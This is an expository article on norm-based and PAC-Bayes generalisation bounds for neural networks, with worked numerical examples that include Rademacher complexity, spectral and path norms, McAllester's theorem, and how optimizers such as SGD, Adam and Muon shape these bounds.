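# Norm-based and PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds for neural networks, and how they depend on the optimizer

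## What is a generalisation bound, and why compute one when a test set exists?

A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on how often a trained classifier will err on new data. The limit holds with a stated probability, often 95% or 99%, if the new data come from the same source as the training data. In research on neural networks, the term usually refers to limits computed from the training data and the trained weights, without a separate test set. Norm-based bounds use the size of the weights. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") compare two probability distributions over networks, one fixed in advance and one that reflects the outcome of training.

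Both kinds of bound depend on the weights found in training, which depend on the optimizer, the rule for updating the weights at each step. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many quantities of this sort are fragile, meaning that switching the optimizer or changing its step size can alter their values drastically while the network's accuracy hardly changes. How much this fragility matters depends on what the bound is used for.

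### Risk, empirical risk and the gap

The standard setting assumes that examples, each an input x with a correct label y, are drawn independently from some fixed but unknown distribution. The risk R(h) of a classifier h, also called its test error, is the probability that h mislabels a fresh example from that distribution. We can't observe the risk directly, but we can compute the empirical risk r(h), or training error, which is the fraction of the training examples that h gets wrong. The generalisation gap is R(h) − r(h), so a network that makes no training errors and mislabels 5% of fresh examples has a gap of five percentage points.

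A generalisation bound is a number B, together with a proof that the true risk R(h) is at most B with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the data. With δ = 0.05, if many teams each collected their own data and computed the bound, we would expect at most about one in twenty to get a value below the true risk. A bound is vacuous when it is no better than a trivial guarantee. For example, an error limit of 100% or more is vacuous because no classifier can do worse.

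Many papers work with something weaker, a generalisation measure. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, use "complexity measure" for a quantity whose lower values should indicate a smaller gap. It may depend on the trained model, the optimizer and the training data, but not on held-out examples. Often it is a bound with the constants and lower-order terms removed, so the guarantee no longer holds. Zhang and Louis use "bound" and "measure" interchangeably, but their values need to be interpreted differently. A bound of 100,000 on an error rate is useless, but a measure with that value may still be informative if the measure rises and falls with the gap.

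### The test-set bound

The simplest generalisation bound uses test examples that played no part in training. A classifier h fixed beforehand misclassifies each independently drawn test example with probability R(h). Let r(h) now denote its error rate on n such examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that R(h) exceeds r(h) + s is at most exp(−2ns²).

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives this by taking the exponential of the difference between risk and empirical risk, multiplied by n and a free parameter t. Markov's inequality then limits the chance that this exponential is large, and choosing the best t gives the stated result. Setting exp(−2ns²) equal to δ and solving for s yields the test-set bound:

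R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Suppose a network gets 5% of 10,000 test examples wrong and we want to bound its risk with 95% confidence. Then δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) ≈ 3.0, and √(3.0/20,000) ≈ 0.012. The risk is therefore at most 6.2%, which is 1.2 percentage points above the observed error. Halving that gap would take four times as many test examples.

Even this limit overstates the uncertainty, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every true error rate, including 50%, where the measured error varies most. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends computing the binomial tail exactly, which he describes as essentially perfectly tight. For the network above, this lowers the limit to about 5.4%.

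The formula uses only the network's errors on the test set, so two networks that make the same number of errors on the same test set get the same bound, whatever their size and whichever optimizer trained them. The bound is valid only if the test examples are drawn independently from the right distribution and the classifier is chosen without knowledge of them. A researcher who tries a thousand networks on the test set and keeps the best violates the second condition, as does someone who applies the formula to training data.

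### Why the training set needs a different argument

Hoeffding's inequality holds for a single classifier chosen before the data arrive. Training chooses the classifier afterwards, based on how well it does on those examples. If 1,000 classifiers guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. That classifier would have zero empirical risk, but it would still get half of new questions wrong on average.

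Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, describes an experiment that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published in 2017. They gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network they trained reached zero training error but did no better than chance on the test set, with an error rate near 90%. Hoeffding's formula, misapplied to the 50,000 training images, would have put the risk below 0.6%.

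The usual fix is uniform convergence. The theorem limits the largest gap in a whole class of classifiers, so the limit covers whichever one training selects. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, says a theorem must control many hypotheses at once because the learner chooses its hypothesis after seeing the sample.

For a class of M classifiers the proof takes one extra step, the union bound. The chance that at least one classifier has a misleadingly low empirical risk is no more than the sum of the individual chances, M·exp(−2ns²). Solving for s as before gives, for every h in the class at once,

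R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ln(M/δ) / 2n )

The allowance therefore grows with the logarithm of M, the number of classifiers to choose from, so the increase can be small. With 10,000 training examples and 95% confidence, a choice among a million classifiers raises the allowance from 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points. But if each weight in a network is a 32-bit number, every additional weight adds about 22 to ln M. With 50,000 training examples, the allowance passes 100% at roughly 4,500 weights, and modern networks have millions or more.

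Counting every network equally is wasteful, though. In Langford's version, the researcher assigns each classifier c a weight P(c) before seeing the training data, with the weights summing to one, and ln(1/P(c)) replaces ln M. His example is a forecaster that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 of 100 days. If those are test days, the square-root formula gives a 90% confidence interval of 26% to 50% for the risk. If they are training days, and the classifier was given a weight of 0.1 in advance, the interval widens to 22% to 54%.

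PAC-Bayes bounds extend this weighting to networks whose weights vary continuously. Norm-based bounds either cover only networks with small weights or become looser as the weights grow. Both replace the parameter count with a quantity that depends on the trained weights, which is how the optimizer affects the bound. Nagarajan also proves that in some settings every uniform-convergence bound is vacuous.

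### Certifying a network and explaining it

One reason to compute a bound from the training data is to certify a network, that is, to get a trustworthy number for its risk. A test set also provides one, but it uses examples that could have improved the network. Langford points out that for some pairs of learning algorithm and problem, training on those extra examples would have cut the true error from 50% to zero. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) studies how to use all the available data both to train the network and to certify it.

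So far, test sets have remained more informative than generalisation bounds. Their advantage should be smallest when data are scarce. Foong and colleagues (2021) examined this case in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, taking 30 examples as a typical dataset size. They used artificial one-dimensional classification tasks, for which they could numerically optimise both the prior distribution and the form of the PAC-Bayes bound. The optimised bounds matched commonly used test-set bounds, but the tightest test-set bounds still gave better guarantees. The gap is larger for neural networks, for which *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best available bounds as significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data.

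The other reason to compute a bound is to help explain why a network generalises. A test set can show that a network misclassifies 5% of new images, but not why its error is that low when the same network, trained on random labels, would have memorised them. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) calls the test-set bound "essentially silent" as a theory, because its sharp estimate depends on every detail of one set of weights and one data distribution.

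Nagarajan describes how a training-data bound could do better. The approach is to train a network in the ordinary way, look for a property that the optimizer produces without explicit regularization, such as a small weight norm, and prove that any network with this property has a small gap. The precedent is the support vector machine, a linear classifier with weight vector w whose gap is at most of order √(‖w‖²/n), regardless of the number of weights. Norms also tend to be larger after training on random labels than on true ones, so a bound of this form could in principle distinguish the two networks.

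The test-set bound certifies a network's error but does not explain why the network generalises. A proof can be meant to establish a causal link between some property of a network and good generalisation, but Jiang and colleagues point out that it gives no evidence of such a link in actual networks if the proved limit on error is above 100%. This weakens a common defence of these vacuous bounds, which is that their constants are crude and their real use is to identify which properties matter. Defenders have to rely instead on experiments that check whether the quantity moves with test error. A tight bound is not guaranteed to explain generalisation either, since Zhang and Louis report a worry that bounds optimised for tightness lose qualitative insight.

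The optimizer affects the two purposes differently. Suppose a change of optimizer multiplies a bound by ten but leaves accuracy unchanged. The bound is still true, though less useful as a certificate. The change is a bigger problem if the bound is meant to explain why the network generalises, because its value now differs between two networks that generalise equally well.

### Margins, norms and the training loss

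A classification network computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative margin means an error. If an image of a cat receives scores of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, the margin is 3. Jiang and colleagues summarise the margins on a training set by their tenth percentile, which is less sensitive to a few odd examples than the minimum.

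Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss rather than the error rate, because most small changes in the weights leave the error rate unchanged and so give no direction in which to move. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, which is the exponential of that class's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The cat image above has a loss of 0.066. Doubling all three scores would reduce it to 0.003 without changing the prediction. Because the loss never quite reaches zero, training can keep enlarging the scores after the network classifies every training example correctly.

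Most of the weights are in matrices, one or more per layer. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Both can be computed from the singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches a particular set of perpendicular directions. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The 100-by-100 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 10.

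Weight decay acts on these norms directly. At each step it shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction, in addition to the update from the loss gradient.

### Three optimizers

The gradient g lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The optimizers below all estimate g at step t from a small random batch of training examples and use a learning rate η to set the step size, but they differ in how they turn gradients into steps.

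Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum keeps a decaying sum of past gradients, M_t = μM_{t−1} + g_t, where μ is below 1, such as 0.9. It then subtracts that sum, scaled by the learning rate η, from the weights: W_t = W_{t−1} − ηM_t, so doubling every gradient would double every step.

Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) keeps two running averages for each weight, m_t of the gradient and v_t of its square. It corrects both for having started at zero, then updates the weight by W_t = W_{t−1} − η·m_t/(√v_t + ε), where the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v_t cancels the overall scale of the gradients, so a single step rarely moves any weight by much more than η.

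Muon, by Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), takes the momentum matrix M_t of SGD and sets all its singular values to one while keeping its singular vectors. It factorises M_t as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and applies the update W_t = W_{t−1} − ηUVᵀ. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) notes that one step therefore changes a layer by at most η in spectral norm. The exact factorisation would be slow, so the usual shortcut, described in *NorMuon* (2025), is about five rounds of a matrix polynomial called the Newton–Schulz iteration. Practitioners apply Muon only to the weight matrices of hidden layers and use Adam or a similar method for the remaining weights.

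For a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix whose gradient entries are all equal, Adam's first step has a spectral norm of about 1,000η, compared with η for an exact Muon step.

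## How is a bound computed from the norms of the weights?

A norm-based bound replaces the count of classifiers with a limit on how well networks with small weights can fit random noise on the training inputs. The calculation goes through the network one layer at a time, and each layer contributes its norm as a factor, so the bound contains the product of all the layers' norms.

### Rademacher complexity

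Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random noise. Toss a fair coin for each of the n training inputs and record ε_i = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then look for the function h in the class H that agrees most with the tosses, in the sense that the average of ε_i·h(x_i) is as large as possible. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of this best agreement:

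Rad(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ ε_i h(x_i) ]

If H contains a single function, the complexity is zero, because heads and tails cancel on average. If the functions in H have outputs between −1 and +1 and can produce every pattern of +1s and −1s on the inputs, the complexity is 1, the maximum. The experiment with random labels on CIFAR-10 showed that a large network can fit nearly any pattern, so a useful bound requires restricting the weights.

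Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use a standard theorem to turn this complexity into a limit on the risk. They pick a threshold γ > 0 and replace the count of errors with the ramp loss. This loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative and 0 when the margin is at least γ, with a straight line in between. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network f in the class F satisfies

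R(f) ≤ r_γ(f) + 2 Rad(F_γ) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Here r_γ(f) is the average ramp loss on the training set, and F_γ is the set of functions that map a labelled example to a network's ramp loss on it. The last term is small, about 0.018 for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, so the hard part is bounding the middle term. The ramp has slope 1/γ, and applying a function of slope at most s to every output multiplies Rademacher complexity by at most s. This is why γ appears in the denominator of the bounds below.

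For linear classifiers such as the support vector machine, the bound depends on the norm of the weights and not on the number of parameters. Let h(x) = w·x, where w has length at most M and every input has length at most B. The agreement with the tosses ε_i is w·(Σ ε_i x_i)/n. It is largest when w has length M and points in the same direction as the sum, so the maximum is M/n times the length of the sum. The expected squared length of the sum is Σ‖x_i‖², because the cross terms average to zero, so its expected length is at most B√n. Therefore Rad(H) ≤ MB/√n. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) takes this as its model for a bound on deep networks.

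### Removing one layer at a time

A feedforward network alternates matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With d layers it computes

f(x) = W_d ReLU( W_{d−1} ⋯ ReLU( W_1 x ) )

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is small enough to work through by hand. Let the rows of W_1 be (1, 2) and (0, 1), and let the output weights W_2 be (3, 1). The network computes 3·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₂). For the input (1, 1), the hidden units have values 3 and 1, and the output is 10.

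Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, bounded the complexity of such networks by removing layers from the top. The first step repeats the linear calculation. The top layer contributes at most its Frobenius norm, multiplied by the length of the coin-weighted sum of the signals that reach it. Those signals have just passed through a ReLU, and removing the ReLU from the expression costs at most a factor of 2. What remains has the same form with one layer fewer, so the same step applies again, all the way down to the inputs. For networks whose layers have Frobenius norms of at most ‖W_1‖_F, …, ‖W_d‖_F, this gives

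Rad ≤ 2^(d−1) · ‖W_1‖_F ⋯ ‖W_d‖_F · B/√n

The formula for the bound does not include the width of the layers, so the bound holds even for infinitely wide layers. In the small network, the two norms are √6 ≈ 2.45 and √10 ≈ 3.16. Their product is about 7.75, and the factor of 2 for the single ReLU raises it to about 15.5.

The parameter norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, is simpler to compute. For the small network, it is √16 = 4. Neyshabur and colleagues show that a network with d layers and parameter norm μ has a product of Frobenius norms of at most (μ/√d)^d, with equality when all the layers have the same norm. Here this upper limit is 8, slightly above the actual product of 7.75. Weight decay lowers the parameter norm and therefore this upper limit, by a larger factor in deeper networks.

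The factor 2^(d−1) is a serious weakness because it reaches 512 with only ten layers. Neyshabur and colleagues also found that their layer-by-layer argument could not avoid exponential growth for ReLU networks. They constructed a class of functions on three data points for which adding a layer raises the complexity by a twelfth, even though the absolute values of each new unit's incoming weights sum to at most 1.

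### The spectral margin bound

The Frobenius norm can greatly overstate how much a layer amplifies a signal, as it does for the identity matrix. Bartlett and colleagues use the spectral norm, written ‖W_i‖₂ here, and account for the remaining size of each matrix in a separate correction. They define the spectral complexity of a network as

C(f) = ( ∏ ρ_i ‖W_i‖₂ ) · ( Σ ( ‖W_iᵀ − V_iᵀ‖_{2,1} / ‖W_i‖₂ )^(2/3) )^(3/2)

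and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network f and every γ > 0 satisfy

R(f) ≤ r_γ(f) + Õ( ‖X‖ · C(f) · ln(h) / (γn) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) )

The product in C(f) is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. The number ρ_i is the steepest slope of the nonlinear function in layer i, and it is 1 for the ReLU.

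The sum in C(f) is the correction. Its (2,1) norm is applied to the transpose of W_i − V_i, where V_i is a reference matrix fixed in advance, so it adds up the lengths of the rows of W_i − V_i, one for each unit. Zero is a natural reference for an ordinary network. For a residual network, in which each block adds a change to its input, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix. When the reference is zero, each ratio in the sum is at least 1, so the correction for d layers is at least d^(3/2).

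In the risk bound, r_γ(f) is no larger than the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most γ. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared input lengths, so if every input has length B, ‖X‖/n equals B/√n, as in the linear case. The largest dimension of any layer, including the input, is h, which appears only inside a logarithm. The Õ notation omits constants and further logarithms. If the norm limits are fixed in advance, the full multiplier of ‖X‖·C(f)/(γn) is 72·ln(2h)·ln(n), or about 5,900 with 50,000 examples and a largest dimension of 1,000.

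In the small network, W_1 and W_2 have spectral norms 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 and √10 ≈ 3.16. Their product, 7.63, is almost equal to the true Lipschitz constant, √58 ≈ 7.62. This is the most the output can change when the input moves by one unit while both hidden units are active, where the network computes 3x₁ + 7x₂. The row lengths of W_1 add up to 3.24, which is 1.34 times its spectral norm, and the same ratio for W_2 is 1. These ratios give a correction of 3.30, so the spectral complexity is about 7.63 × 3.30 ≈ 25.2.

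The proof replaces the infinitely many possible networks with a finite list. For each layer, it constructs a finite set of matrices that approximate every permitted W_i closely enough on the data. Each layer above an error multiplies it by at most that layer's spectral norm, so the bound contains the product of spectral norms. The exponents 2/3 and 3/2 come from dividing the total error among the layers to keep the list short. The logarithm of the list's length then takes the place of ln M in the union bound.

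Most optimizers do not limit the size of the weights, so a trained network's norms have no limit fixed in advance. Golowich et al. and Bartlett et al. both handle this by dividing the possible norms into ranges, proving the bound for each range with a small share of the failure probability δ, and adding up the shares. This makes the bound modestly larger, and the final formula uses the norms that training produced.

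### Why the margin needs normalising

Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every score and margin ten times larger but changes no predictions. Nagarajan points out that a valid bound therefore cannot depend on the margin γ without also depending on the norms. A bound proportional to 1/(γ√n) would shrink to a tenth of its value each time we did this. Enough repetitions would bring it close to zero for any network that fits its training data, even one trained on random labels. In the spectral bound with zero reference matrices, the norm term C(f) also grows tenfold, so C(f)/γ stays the same.

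The norms are also uninformative without the margin. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) notes that the number of errors doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs, while the norm is meaningful only relative to that scale. Its version of the Frobenius measure is (1/γ²)·∏ 4‖W_i‖_F². This is essentially the earlier product divided by the margin γ, then squared, so the factor of 2 per layer becomes 4.

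The spectral bound holds for all values of γ at once, so after training we can choose the γ that gives the smallest bound. Increasing γ shrinks the complexity term but raises r_γ(f), because more training examples have margins below γ.

Bartlett and colleagues tested the normalisation on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, using plain SGD with a step size of 0.01 and no weight decay. When trained on CIFAR-10, the network had similar margins whether the labels were true or random. Once divided by the spectral complexity and the size of the data, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels than for true ones. The norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, while the distribution of normalised margins converged. Adding weight decay did not visibly change that distribution.

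Normalised margins were about as small for CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs in 100 classes, as for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the large test error they observed on CIFAR-100, but it also suggests a limit of the measure, because a network can learn something from CIFAR-100 and nothing useful from random labels. All their main runs used the same optimizer and step size, so they don't show whether normalised margins stay the same when the optimizer changes.

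### How depth enters the bound

Golowich and colleagues returned to the Frobenius product and reduced its explicit dependence on depth. They multiply the quantity inside the Rademacher complexity by a number λ and take its exponential before removing any layers, then take the logarithm at the end. Each ReLU still costs a factor of 2, but these factors now accumulate inside the logarithm, where ln(2^d) is only d·ln 2. Choosing the best λ reduces the dependence further, to the square root of d:

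Rad ≤ ( √(2 ln 2 · d) + 1 ) · ‖W_1‖_F ⋯ ‖W_d‖_F · B/√n

For ten layers the factor in front is 4.7, compared with 512 before.

They also proved a version with no explicit dependence on depth. If a very deep network's product of Frobenius norms is not much larger than its product of spectral norms, at least one of its early layers must be close to a rank-one matrix, which passes on only a single number. Replacing that layer with a rank-one matrix splits the network into a shallow network followed by a function of one variable, whose complexity is easy to limit regardless of how many layers it contains. However, this version improves more slowly with more data because it divides by the fourth root of n instead of the square root, so 50,000 examples reduce the bound by a factor of about 15 instead of 224.

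Spectral norms alone cannot give a bound independent of the network's size. Golowich and colleagues show that the complexity can grow with the square root of the width even when every spectral norm is limited. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) later showed that a size-independent guarantee only needs limits on the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others. However, the result it builds on can require a number of examples exponential in B²/ε², where B is here the norm limit and ε the desired accuracy.

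None of these refinements removes the product of norms, and the lower bounds in both 2017 papers show that a bound based only on each layer's norm generally has to include it. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a constant limit on the product is restrictive. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of at least 2, the product is at least 2^d for a network of depth d, so the bound again grows exponentially with depth.

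If a ten-layer network has a margin of 1 and each layer has a spectral norm of 2, the product of the norms is 1,024. If each layer's norm is 3, the product is 59,049. Dividing these by the square root of the number of examples, about 224 for 50,000 examples, gives 4.6 and 264. Even with every other factor set to 1, both are vacuous as bounds on an error rate, which cannot exceed 1. The correction in the spectral bound, which is at least 10^(3/2) ≈ 32 for ten layers, would raise them to at least 145 and 8,350.

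Increasing each norm by half therefore increases the bound 58-fold. For the product to stay below 224, ten layers with equal spectral norms would each need a norm under about 1.72. An optimizer that produces somewhat larger norms in every layer, without a matching increase in the margins, can greatly increase the bound.

### The path norm

Multiplying layer norms also ignores how the layers connect. Suppose a network has one input and two hidden units, with first-layer weights 100 and 0 and output weights 0 and 100. Each layer has a spectral norm of 100, so the product is 10,000, but the output is always zero because the only hidden unit that responds to the input has an output weight of zero. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, give cases like this as a reason to prefer the path norm, which is zero here.

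Neyshabur and colleagues introduced the path norm as a way to measure the combined influence of the weights. For every path from an input to the output, multiply the weights along the path and square the result. The path norm is the square root of the sum:

path norm = √( Σ over paths of ( product of the weights on the path )² )

The small network from earlier has four paths. Their products are 3·1 = 3, 3·2 = 6, 1·0 = 0 and 1·1 = 1. The squares of these products add up to 46, so the path norm is √46, or about 6.78. For comparison, the product of spectral norms was 7.63 and the parameter norm was 4.

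A network with 1,000 inputs, nine hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output has 10^30 paths, too many to list. Instead, one can square every weight, run a single forward pass on an input of all ones, add up the outputs and take the square root. In the small network, the squared first-layer rows are (1, 4) and (0, 1), so the hidden units have values 5 and 1. The squared output weights are 9 and 1, so the output is 9·5 + 1·1 = 46, as before. The method works because each unit's value is the sum of the squared products of the weights along all the paths that reach it. The ReLU has no effect because none of the numbers are negative.

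*Path-SGD* (2015) introduced an optimizer based on a path-based norm, because such a norm stays the same when one rescales the weights in a way that leaves the network's output unchanged.

The strongest guarantees use a different version, the L1 path norm, which adds the absolute values of the products without squaring them. For the small network it is 3 + 6 + 0 + 1 = 10. If neither input changes by more than 1, the output can change by at most 10, and it does change by exactly 10 when the input moves from (1, 1) to (2, 2). Neyshabur and colleagues proved that networks of depth d with an L1 path norm of at most φ have Rademacher complexity of at most

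2^d · φ · b · √( ln(2D) / n )

where D is the number of inputs and b the largest absolute value of any input coordinate.

The squared path norm, for which Jiang and colleagues gave the forward-pass formula, cannot provide a comparable guarantee for networks with more than two layers unless their width is also limited. It is therefore best understood as a generalisation measure. A value of 6.78 does not bound the error rate, or even the Lipschitz constant, which is 7.62 for this network.

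### Extending the path norm to modern networks

Early path-norm bounds did not cover all the components of modern image classifiers. These networks often have skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers, and max-pooling units, which keep only the largest of several values. Gonon and colleagues extended the bound to ReLU networks with both, as well as biases and multiple outputs. Their bound allows any pattern of connections without loops, but it does not cover attention, the central mechanism in today's language models.

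Their proof uses the exponential trick of Golowich and colleagues but removes single units, since such networks may not have clear layers. If training always returns a network with an L1 path norm of at most φ, then the expected gap between test and training loss is at most

4σ/n · L · C · φ

Here σ/n is of order 1/√n and depends on the size of the inputs. L is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the network's outputs, which is √2 for cross-entropy. C grows only as the square root of the depth, apart from logarithmic factors.

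Gonon and colleagues also found that the forward-pass shortcut gives wrong answers for networks with max-pooling. A max-pooling unit passes on only the largest of its inputs, but the path norm has to count the paths through all of them. They fix this by making these units add their inputs instead during the calculation.

They then computed the bound for ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, on 1.27 million images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The part of the formula other than L and φ was 0.088, so an L1 path norm of around 10 would have made the bound informative. The actual L1 path norm was 1.3 × 10^30, and for the deeper networks they tested it was too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic. The size depends heavily on the choice of norm, as the squared path norm of the same ResNet-18 was only about 250.

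Repeatedly removing the smallest weights and retraining the network also reduced the path norm. Each round cut it by a factor of roughly three to ten, and after 19 rounds it was about 10^17. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned networks were more accurate on test images than the original. The path norm can therefore fall by several orders of magnitude without a change of optimizer or a loss of accuracy.

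### Norm-based bounds since 2025

Recent work has mostly extended these bounds rather than replaced them. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the Rademacher complexity of norm-constrained networks with an arbitrary activation function. It obtains the lower bound by showing that the class of networks contains a set of linear functions, or close approximations to them. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) works with a spectral complexity of the form ∏‖W_i‖₂² · Σ(‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖₂²), which earlier researchers had obtained through a PAC-Bayes argument. Bartlett and colleagues had already shown that this earlier bound is never better than theirs, apart from logarithmic factors.

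In *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025) bound the squared error on a test set, for a network with zero training loss, by the product of two factors. The first is the larger of 1 and the squared Lipschitz constant of the map from the first hidden layer to the output. The second is the average squared distance from each test example to the nearest training example, where the distance includes the difference in labels and is measured after applying the first layer's weights to the inputs.

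When the number of training examples is at most the input dimension, an explicit formula gives a network with zero training loss in which every later layer has a spectral norm of 1, so the product of norms disappears from the bound. In experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the resulting bound was within 22% of the true test error on average. But computing it requires the test examples and their labels, so it cannot replace a test set. The network is also constructed without an optimizer, and ordinary training may not find one with such small norms.

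Rademacher complexity measures how well the best-fitting network within the norm limits can fit random noise, even if the optimizer would never reach that network. *Learning in the Right Directions* (2026) proposes a version adjusted to the training algorithm, following 2023 work by Sachs and colleagues on hypothesis classes that depend on both the algorithm and the data.

The standard bounds depend on the norms of the trained weights. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes this as a practical limitation, because theory cannot yet predict those norms and one has to train the network to measure them.

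## How is a PAC-Bayes bound computed?

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average risk of the networks we get by adding random noise to the trained weights. The bound is low when these noisy networks still classify the training examples well and the distance from the trained weights to a reference point fixed in advance is small relative to the size of the noise. The calculation doesn't use a product of layer norms, although one can derive a spectral-norm bound from a PAC-Bayes bound.

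### McAllester's theorem

David McAllester proved the first theorems of this kind in the late 1990s. Of the two distributions they compare, the prior P must not depend on the training data, while the posterior Q may depend on them in any way. Let R(Q) and r(Q) be the average risk and the average training error of networks drawn from Q. In the version that Jiang and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

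R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) ) / ( 2(n − 1) ) )

The KL divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(q/p) over networks drawn from Q, where q and p are the probabilities (or densities) that Q and P give to the network. It is zero when Q equals P. If the prior P spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 networks and the posterior Q spreads its probability evenly over ten of them, the divergence is ln 100 ≈ 4.6. If Q picks a single network, it is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9.

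This last case is Langford's weighted union bound again, with ln(1/P(c)) as the penalty for choosing classifier c, plus a small extra term, ln n. It doesn't work for a network with continuous weights, because a continuous prior gives each setting of the weights zero probability, so the divergence would be infinite. The posterior therefore has to cover a region of weights, which is the reason for adding noise.

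Despite their names, the prior and posterior do not have to come from Bayesian statistics. The theorem holds even if the prior is a poor guess, but the KL divergence will then be large and the bound loose.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof starts with a single network h chosen before the data arrive. Let g(h) be its generalisation gap, or zero if the gap is negative. By Hoeffding's inequality, g(h) exceeds s with probability at most exp(−2ns²). This makes large gaps rare enough that the average of exp(2(n − 1)g(h)²) over possible training sets is at most n.

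We then also average this quantity over networks drawn from the prior. Because the prior does not depend on the training set, the overall average is still at most n. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the average over the prior is at most n/δ.

The next step is a change of measure, which turns a statement about the prior into one about the posterior. For any function φ of the network,

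average of φ over Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( average of exp(φ) over P )

To see why, rewrite the average over P as an average of exp(φ)·p/q over Q. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and the logarithm of exp(φ)·p/q is φ − ln(q/p). Setting φ = 2(n − 1)g² gives

2(n − 1) · (average of g² over Q) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)

Dividing by 2(n − 1) and taking the square root gives McAllester's bound, because the average of g is at most the square root of the average of g². The only probabilistic step depends on the prior and not on Q, so the inequality holds for all posteriors Q at once and we can choose Q after training.

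### The small-kl form

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful when error rates are low, as it was for the test-set bound. A sharper version of the theorem, due to Langford and Seeger, compares the two error rates with a KL divergence of their own:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

This "small kl" measures how different two coins are that come up heads with probabilities q and p. As Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, state the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior satisfies

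kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) ) / (n − 1)

The upper bound on the risk is the largest p for which kl(r(Q)‖p) is at most the right-hand side. This p has no simple formula, but Newton's method finds it quickly. McAllester's form follows from the inequality 2(q − p)² ≤ kl(q‖p).

The small-kl form improves most on McAllester's form when the noisy networks make almost no training errors. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05, no training errors and a KL divergence of 500, McAllester's form limits the risk to 7.2% and the small-kl form limits it to 1.0%. The small-kl limit stays below 100% however large the KL divergence is, so a value under 100% does not by itself make the bound informative.

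Other versions differ in their constants. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) states a version by Maurer that replaces ln(n/δ) with ln(2√n/δ) and 2(n − 1) with 2n. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this lowers the logarithm from 13.8 to 9.1, which hardly matters once the KL divergence is in the thousands.

### The calculation with Gaussian noise

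For neural networks, researchers usually make both the prior and the posterior Gaussian, because the KL divergence then has an exact formula. The first step is to choose the centre of the prior. Dziugaite and Roy see good reasons to choose a point other than zero, which would be the natural choice by symmetry. The random initial weights w₀ are a valid centre because they do not depend on the training data.

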